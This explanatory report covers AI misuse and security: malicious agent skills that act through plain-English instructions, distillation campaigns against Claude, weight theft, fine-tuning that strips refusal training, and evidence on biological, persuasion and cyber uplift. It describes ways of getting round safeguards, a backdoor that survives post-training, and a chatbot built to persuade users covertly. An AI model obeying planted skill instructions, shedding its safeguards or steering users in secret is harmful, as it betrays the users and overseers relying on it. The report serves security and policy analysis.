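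Skills are add-ons that let an agent do a new task, often through written instructions. OpenClaw, a popular agent, gets them from the ClawHub marketplace and gives them broad access to the user's computer. By February, VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from one publisher, who consistently used them to deliver malware. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* found a critical security problem in 534 skills, 13.4% of those it examined. Many of these may have been carelessly written rather than malicious, since Snyk counted only eight confirmed malicious skills still available to install at publication.

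ClawHub responded by scanning skills and blocking the ones it flagged. Between February and May, Palo Alto Networks still found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked, and nobody knows how many others the researchers missed. Skills are harder to scan than packages, because a skill can do harm through plain English instructions to the agent, with no malicious code for a scanner to find.

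## Distillation, stolen weights and public weights

A developer can lose control of a model's abilities in several ways. A rival can copy them by training on the model's outputs (distillation), a thief can steal the weights, or the developer can publish the weights.

Whether a safeguard still applies to a copied or downloaded model depends mainly on where the safeguard is. Account bans, logs and separate classifiers run on the developer's machines, so they don't come with the model. Refusal training changes the weights, so it still has an effect when someone copies them, though further training can undo it.

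| Safeguard | After distillation | After theft or open release |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans and monitoring | lost | lost |
| Separate classifiers | lost | lost, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |
| Refusal training | not copied, unless the examples include refusals | present, but removable |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | the copy may learn it elsewhere | still missing until someone trains it back in |

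### Training one model on another's answers

Suppose a company wants to make its model better at fixing software by copying a stronger one. The stronger model is the teacher, and the company's model is the student.

1. The company collects a large set of prompts, such as broken programs with a description of the fault.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get.
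3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the repaired programs.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers one token at a time.
5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself and earns a reward for solving them.

In step 4, let *x* be a prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … the tokens of the teacher's answer. If *q* is the probability that the student gives to each token, training reduces the sum

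−log *q*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *q*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − …

The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. Distillation originally meant training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Those probabilities are more informative than the answer alone, but commercial services seldom provide them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" is a better name for the current practice.

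A model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before it answers, is often more useful to a student model than the answer. The trace shows the steps, whereas a bare solution to a hard problem teaches the student little about how to solve the next one. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, considers the data very hard to train on without the trace (Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

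The student model learns only what its training examples contain. If a company collects examples of the teacher model repairing software, almost none of them will be refusals, so the student won't learn to refuse what the teacher refuses.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had traced further campaigns to seven Chinese labs, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives much larger counts. The last column of the table shows each count divided by the length of its period.

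| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high, so the totals make a poor ranking. A high daily rate over a short period may only reflect the busiest stretch that Anthropic found.

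These figures also depend on which accounts Anthropic connects to which company. In June it had told US senators that Alibaba was responsible for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The periods overlap, so the later figure could reflect more traffic, better detection or both.

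According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using Kimi (Moonshot's model) or DeepSeek. Some of what they typed was sensitive, including working credentials for a Russian government database.

Relayed requests are hard to spot because they come from people doing real work. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. By contrast, Alibaba's campaign averaged more than 850 requests per account per day at its peak. A volume limit strict enough to catch Moonshot would also have blocked many honest customers.

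The companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours, according to a Taiwanese report (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*). Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when the paper covered the earlier accusation in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's commerce ministry says similar charges by US officials have no basis in fact or law (Caixin, 2026, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*).

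In July, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling US models, including Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). This is a good answer about Fable 5, and Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. But it doesn't answer Anthropic's September accusation, which concerns the older Opus models and a period that began two and a half months before K3's launch. That accusation still rests on Anthropic's own data, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names.

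### How much ability the student gains

The number of exchanges a company collected doesn't measure how much its model learned from them. The most direct test would be to train the same student model with and without the teacher's answers, but none of the accused companies has published such a comparison. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

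Outside estimates of how much distillation helps are lower than the political language suggests. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examines whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. It gives what it calls a weak guess that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. With a fourfold reduction, a company in that position would still need two and a half times the computing power it has.

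Some of Epoch AI's evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its R1 model into smaller open models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME and 62.1% on GPQA. One with 1.5 billion scored 28.9% and 33.8%, and guessing would get about 25% on GPQA. A distilled model needs enough capacity to hold what it copies, and Epoch AI would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller than the original kept the same broad abilities. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than on other tasks.

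The labs probably aren't short of data. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged only 500 tokens, 151 million of them would total about 75 billion. But many of these exchanges may have been steps in the same long task, and Lambert says the hardest part is often finding good prompts.

Lambert argues that distillation helps most early in post-training, when a teacher's examples can get a model started in an area it handles badly. As labs put more effort into the long process of filtering and reinforcement learning that follows, those examples contribute less to the final result. The strongest model also often isn't the best teacher. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that distillation helps but isn't the main source of Chinese progress.

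A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that covertly distilled models look comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but don't match it overall. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes this, citing the hacking abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. But if a distilled model beats the original at something, at least part of that ability must have come from elsewhere.

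Cutting off distillation would therefore probably slow these companies without stopping them. For security, a student model's ranking matters less than whether it can do something dangerous. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning carries over. A developer that blocks only dangerous questions would not stop a student model from gaining abilities this way.

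### When distillation is illicit

Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's capabilities without permission. It doesn't object to distillation itself. 林 reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation to improve its own models.

The dispute is confusing because it combines several complaints. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud, whatever the account holder does next. Training on outputs against the provider's terms is a breach of contract. Sending customers' conversations to another company without telling them is a privacy violation in many places. It is much less clear whether copying the outputs is also theft, and several experts Shen quotes point out that a model's output is not under copyright. Someone could accept the first three complaints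 and still reject the White House's phrase "stealing proprietary US technology".

Lambert (2026), in *The Distillation Panic*, similarly objects that the term "distillation attack" confuses a technique that every lab uses with the abuse of an API. He argues that this confusion is now driving bills in Congress aimed at US companies that build on Chinese models. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

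The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* argues that distillation threatens national security, besides breaking terms of use and helping Chinese labs catch up, because it contributes to models that serve the Chinese military and police and may lack the original's safeguards. Fudan University, in Shanghai, interprets the White House memorandum as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests. Both claims can be true, since a policy can respond to a real military risk and also protect an industry.

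Academic projects are harder to classify. *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark of defences, lists Stanford's Alpaca among the small open models that gained substantial abilities from a commercial model's outputs. Alpaca's makers worked openly and on a small scale, so Anthropic's definition would exclude the project, while a definition based only on the owner's permission would include it.

### Countermeasures and their limits

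Anthropic looks for signs that many accounts belong to one organisation so that it can ban them together, and it can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. It has also trained classifiers to recognise extraction attempts. But a single distillation query looks just like a legitimate one, a problem for these methods that *DistillGuard* describes. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the leading companies' efforts against misuse have had mixed success, and that stricter prevention makes products harder to use.

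A provider can also make each answer less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the parts of a conversation that come before the hidden reasoning. Hiding full traces also makes it harder for honest developers to find out why an agent went wrong.

Persistent attackers still get through. One lab sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Blocking can also push attackers to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities because of the model's safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it judged less well protected.

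Researchers have tried to alter a model's reasoning traces so that people can still use them but student models learn badly from them. Earlier methods made the teacher model's own answers worse. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten traces cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%. But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that such defences are likely to fail against an attacker who trains the student further.

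Test conditions matter as much for distillation defences as for jailbreaks. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes stating how many queries the attacker can make and how many different prompts they have. A defence that withstands 10,000 queries might be useless against 151 million.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which slightly changes the teacher's choice of words so that a student trained on its outputs picks up a statistical pattern that the teacher's owner can test for. This can't prevent copying, but it could provide the independent evidence that the current dispute lacks. It would show that a model had learned from Claude's outputs, though not whether its developer had collected them through fake accounts or bought them from someone else.

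An API can also leak pieces of the model or its training data. A model's last layer turns *h* internal numbers into a score for each of many thousands of possible next tokens, so the scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. With enough scores, an outsider can work out *h* and much of the layer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20, and OpenAI and Google then changed their services. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) got ChatGPT to reproduce over 10,000 memorised passages for $200. Neither method comes close to copying a model's abilities, because one layer is a tiny part of a model and memorised passages are mainly a risk to privacy and copyright.

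### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, with no loss of quality. The thief needs powerful computers to run a leading model, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack weights, ranging from software flaws to bribery. It defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each would probably stop.

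| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an amateur | one person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | a professional looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | a crime syndicate or an insider | ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | a leading state agency in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | a top state agency in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

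Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would take years and help from national security agencies.

Developers' own statements put them well below that. When Anthropic adopted its "ASL-3" security standard in May 2025, it said the standard should protect against most attackers, including organised criminals. The standard did not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, or by insiders with advanced access to the systems that handle weights. This resembles RAND's level 3 without full protection from insiders. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* use RAND's scale directly. They recommend about level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These are published targets, which companies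 may not meet.

One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it out in 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but would need nearly four months at 100 kilobytes a second, which gives the company much more time to notice. A thief could shorten this by storing each weight less precisely, though that would make the model somewhat worse.

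The best-known leaks happened after developers had shared the weights with others. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week they were on a public forum. In early 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the company had shared for early use. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent a leak once a developer has given the weights to someone else.

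### What changes when the weights are public

When a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how the model is used, because people can run it on machines the developer can't see. The developer also can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

It also can't make the model keep refusing. Refusal training leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so a little further training can bring the forbidden answers back. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reduced that model's refusal rate to about 1% on two tests, using a single graphics processor and spending less than $200.

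Hosted models have the same weakness if customers can fine-tune them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for under 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though less, so a company could do this by accident while adapting a model to its work. A host can at least screen the training data and test the fine-tuned model.

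Refusals are so fragile because someone who wants to remove them can train directly against them. The file-path backdoor survived post-training almost intact because ordinary post-training never triggered it and so did little to change it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If further training can bring knowledge back, a developer might do better to keep it out of the original training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents on dangerous biology, then training models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. The stronger filter removed every document flagged by a list of suspicious terms. The weaker one passed flagged documents to a classifier, which let some of them back in. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

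The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of dangerous material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training text, and a determined group that had the right documents could train on more. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had removed.

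Filtering should work best where harm requires rare knowledge rather than general skill, so it probably suits biology better than hacking. Dangerous biology depends partly on specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents. Hacking depends heavily on understanding software, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for programmers.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards harder to train away by simulating attacks during training and rewarding the model for keeping its safeguards afterwards. Their safeguards withstood many attacks that had broken earlier ones. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to the attack, even a different random ordering of the data, could defeat this method and a similar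 one. A defence that survives only the attacks its designers chose is of little use for public weights, because attackers can try as many variations as they like in private.

### The argument over open release

The case for publishing weights is partly practical. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. A small company can adapt one cheaply, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. Open weights also spread power over the technology more widely than a handful of closed services would.

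Public weights also help security research. Microsoft's scanner for backdoors needs access to the weights, and most of the experiments on tampering would have been impossible on closed models. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models are safer because many people examine them, though Meta later seemed to back away from open release. The comparison with open-source software is imperfect. A programmer who finds a bug in shared code can usually identify the faulty line and correct it, but nobody can yet locate a dangerous ability in a model's weights so easily, and old copies would stay in circulation even after a fix.

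The case against publishing weights is that the developer loses control of the model. Every safeguard outside the weights disappears, and users can remove those inside. Publication is also permanent, whereas a developer that delays can still publish later. How much this matters depends on uplift, meaning how much more harm someone could do with the model than with the other means they have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for judging releases by this added risk, and found that earlier research had often failed to measure it.

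On that test, the first open model to reach a dangerous ability matters most. If equally capable weights are already public, another set adds little risk. But each developer can use that reasoning to justify matching the last release or going slightly beyond it, and many small increases in ability can add up to a large one. The reasoning also weakens the case for strict controls on distillation, because the better open models become, the less a company needs to copy a closed one. Lambert suggests that open models may even be easier to learn from.

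Open models have so far trailed the best closed ones, by a gap that Epoch AI described in April 2026 as roughly constant. This gives closed developers some time to see how people misuse a new ability before anyone can download a model that has it. The delay is useful only if defenders act on what they learn, for example by fixing vulnerable software while the strongest hacking models are still available only through an API.

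## Uplift, or what a wrongdoer gains from a model

Uplift is the extra harm that a model makes possible. It is hard to measure because it depends on what the same person would have managed without the model. A dangerous answer may provide no uplift if the person asking could easily have found it elsewhere.

Let *N* be the number of attempts a wrongdoer makes, *p* the chance that each succeeds, and *h* the harm each success does. If the subscript 1 means "with the model" and 0 means "without it", the uplift is

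*N*₁*p*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀*h*₀.

Novices gain mostly from a higher *p*, which may start close to zero. Experts could already do the ordinary version of the task, so they gain by saving time or by attempting something worse, which raises *h*. Lower cost raises *N*, because the same money pays for more attempts. Greater volume also raises *N*, but the limit it eases is working hours rather than money, since a lone fraudster can hold only so many conversations a day.

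### Three test cases

Suppose a would-be poisoner asks a model for a fact that is in a textbook in every university library. If they would have looked it up anyway, the uplift is an afternoon saved. If they would have given up, or wouldn't have known which book to open, the uplift could be much larger. How much uplift public information gives therefore depends on who asks for it. A model can also save a lot of time in finding public information, as the chatbots did in the GAO tests.

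If a model writes an expert-quality plan for someone who can't carry it out, the uplift is zero unless that person can learn the missing skills or recruit someone who has them. A test that grades only the plan doesn't measure whether they can.

The third case is a fraudster who has a model write 10,000 personalised letters. Without the model, the fraudster could have written one letter and sent 10,000 copies, so the uplift is the number of extra victims that personalised letters produce. If a copied letter fools one reader in 10,000 and a personalised one fools one in 1,000, tailoring the letters raises the number of victims from one to ten, an uplift of nine. Measuring uplift by the time a person would need to write all the letters, about 42 weeks of full-time work at ten minutes each, would overstate it.

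### From a capable model to a biological attack

The argument that capable models could lead to a catastrophe is most often about biology, and it needs six things to be true of at least one person or group:

1. They have access to a capable model that will help them.
2. They intend to cause mass harm.
3. They can get the knowledge they need, with the model's help.
4. They have, or can acquire, the practical skill to use it.
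5. They can obtain the materials and equipment.
6. Nobody detects and stops them in time.

The probability of an attack is the product of the probabilities of all six steps, each given the earlier ones. This limits how much a model can add by improving one step. If someone already has an 80% chance of acquiring the knowledge, perfect help with that step raises the overall probability by at most a quarter, but if the chance is only 5%, perfect help could raise the overall probability twentyfold.

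The evidence on access is mixed. According to Anthropic, anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. A wrongdoer would have to jailbreak Fable, get approved for Mythos, or settle for a weaker model with public weights. Intent is harder to study, since volunteers in an experiment aren't planning mass murder. Very few people want to commit it, but as use grows, more of them will have access to a model.

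The evidence is strongest on knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology tasks done at a computer. Those with language models were right over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The share of correct answers rose about 3.4-fold, which is still a large gain.

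### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone and without instruction on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their stock list included materials they didn't need.

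The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did in the model group and five in the internet group.

| Test | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All computer tasks, share correct | about 5% | over 17% |
| Computer task with the largest gain, average score | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long written virology task, average score | 0.582 | 0.534 |
| Laboratory, all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
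| Laboratory, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The trial could easily have missed a benefit from the models in the laboratory, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The model group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it succeeded in the cell-growing task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results fit a small benefit well, but not a tenfold one.

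One reason is that models often got genetic sequences wrong, and novices couldn't spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so the results don't test the fifth premise. The results could also understate what is possible now, because the models used are more than a year old and newer ones do better on biology. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 0.574 on a set of virology questions, compared with 0.221 for experts. In a trial of written virology protocols, people using Mythos Preview averaged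 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody produced a complete protocol. Better models are clearly reducing errors on paper, but it would take another laboratory trial to find out whether the gain at the bench has grown as well.

As for materials, companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, and the same summary reports that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably design sequences that both worked and escaped the screening. There is even less evidence on detection. Anthropic reports that experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 found its advice on logistics and avoiding attention very strong, but no experiment has measured whether such advice would keep a real plot hidden.

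### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons, which roughly correspond to helping novices and helping experts. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential, and to use them. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team developing new weapons with such potential could use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

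Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether a model crosses the CB-1 threshold, so it treats its strongest models as if they do and protects them with classifiers, access controls and security for the weights. Deciding whether a model crosses the CB-2 threshold is harder. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 and then on Opus 5.5, which it says still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

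For the Mythos 5.1 decision, experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide). Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0.

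In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to write a research plan for a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Each team had a biologist and someone skilled at using language models, and two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

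This looks much like a model substituting for scarce expertise. Anthropic agrees that the non-specialists largely closed the gap in this scenario, but bases its verdict on other weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, was too optimistic, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch, some of which were off by a factor of ten or more. These weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that it could guide a whole project, but they could shrink gradually from one model to the next, with no obvious point at which to change the verdict.

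The exercise also had no team without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift directly. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without Mythos 5.1, but people are poor judges of how much a model helps them. In the laboratory trial, the internet group became more convinced over time that models would have helped them, while the group that had models became less convinced.

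### The objection that the thresholds rest on judgement

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of a similar exercise with the next model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 in the Opus 5.5 exercise. The teams had 16 hours, or two working days, so if the graders were right, they worked about seven and a half times faster with the model. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic never says what result would have changed its mind.

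*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also accepts the verdict but raises concerns about how Anthropic reached it. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the chemistry, and Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks. The review also suggests that one automated test may have understated the model's ability, because the people it competed against had an estimated two to ten times the resources. Anthropic has also updated its threshold for novel weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

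Some judgement is unavoidable, since nobody can run a controlled trial of building a new weapon. A single numerical cut-off might be worse, because a developer could end up training models to stay just below it. A company could still say in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold, and let outsiders check the evidence. With three chemists giving scores of about 3, 3 and 0, replacing one could change the overall result.

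Anthropic judged both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, but still gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as Mythos 5. A mistaken judgement would therefore do the public less harm, as long as Anthropic keeps applying these safeguards voluntarily.

### Persuasion, where the model does the work itself

A user's lack of skill hardly matters in persuasion because the model's text is itself the finished product, whereas in biology a person still has to turn the text into physical work.

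In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Compared with a chat about something else, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points further. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A model raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

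The models' advantage came from quantity. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, so someone who used false claims would lose little persuasiveness. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues similarly found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced the harm, but someone who controls the model's instructions can omit that one.

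In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

However, all these participants had agreed to talk. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separates two steps that such experiments combine: people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps at once. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.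 Others used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. Support for a specific payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the first case and 21 in the second. The researchers had picked a topic that should come up easily, and partway through they added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned it.

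The rarity of chances to persuade, which Velez and colleagues emphasise, explains only part of the gap. If the whole effect came from the 60% who met the topic, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is probably a weak form of argument. The timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' effect in their experiments fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked people again five to ten months later.

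Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using AI persuasion with visible results if it worked outside experiments, and that there is no evidence of this. The inference is reasonable for mass persuasion but weaker for fraud, because a fraudster needs only a few people to reply, not a representative sample of voters to sit through a 14-minute argument.

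Whoever controls a popular chatbot is in a different position, because millions of people already talk to it. A one-point shift among ten million voters would be 100,000 votes, but the experiment doesn't establish a shift of that size, because the margin of error on its one-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7. Pushing users harder would also be easier to notice. People noticed in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

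## Misuse found in practice

Most evidence of what criminals and governments do with AI models comes from threat reports, in which AI developers and security companies describe operations they found on their own services or while investigating break-ins. These reports show real use, which experiments on uplift can't, but the cases have no control group, so it takes some care to work out what AI added. It may have let people work faster, do more of the same work, or do something they couldn't have done before.

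### The 832 banned accounts

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned many accounts for using Claude in cyberattacks. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 of these accounts in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, choosing those for which investigators had recorded enough detail about what the users did. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of hacking techniques, which gave 13,873 observations.

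They then scored each account from 0 to 100 for how worrying it was, adding up points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Because the parts are added rather than multiplied, someone who gets working malware from the model can score highly even if there is no known victim.

The share of accounts that scored medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Users' requests changed much less. The median account used the model for 16 techniques in both halves. Observations of account discovery (listing the user accounts on a system) rose by 8.9%, while those of building tools fell by 12%. If many accounts scored near the medium-risk threshold, a modest change in behaviour could have moved a large share of them above it.

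Most of the misuse was preparation. Two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may result from how the scoring works, since someone already inside a victim's network will tend to score higher for impact.

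Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their score. Guru and colleagues conclude that the people who gain most from AI aren't necessarily the most skilled. That may be right, but skilled attackers are probably better at avoiding a ban, and those who avoided one aren't in the data.

### Espionage and extortion

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an espionage actor that it labels GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. It stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, and it took over 300,000 national identity records from one North African agency.

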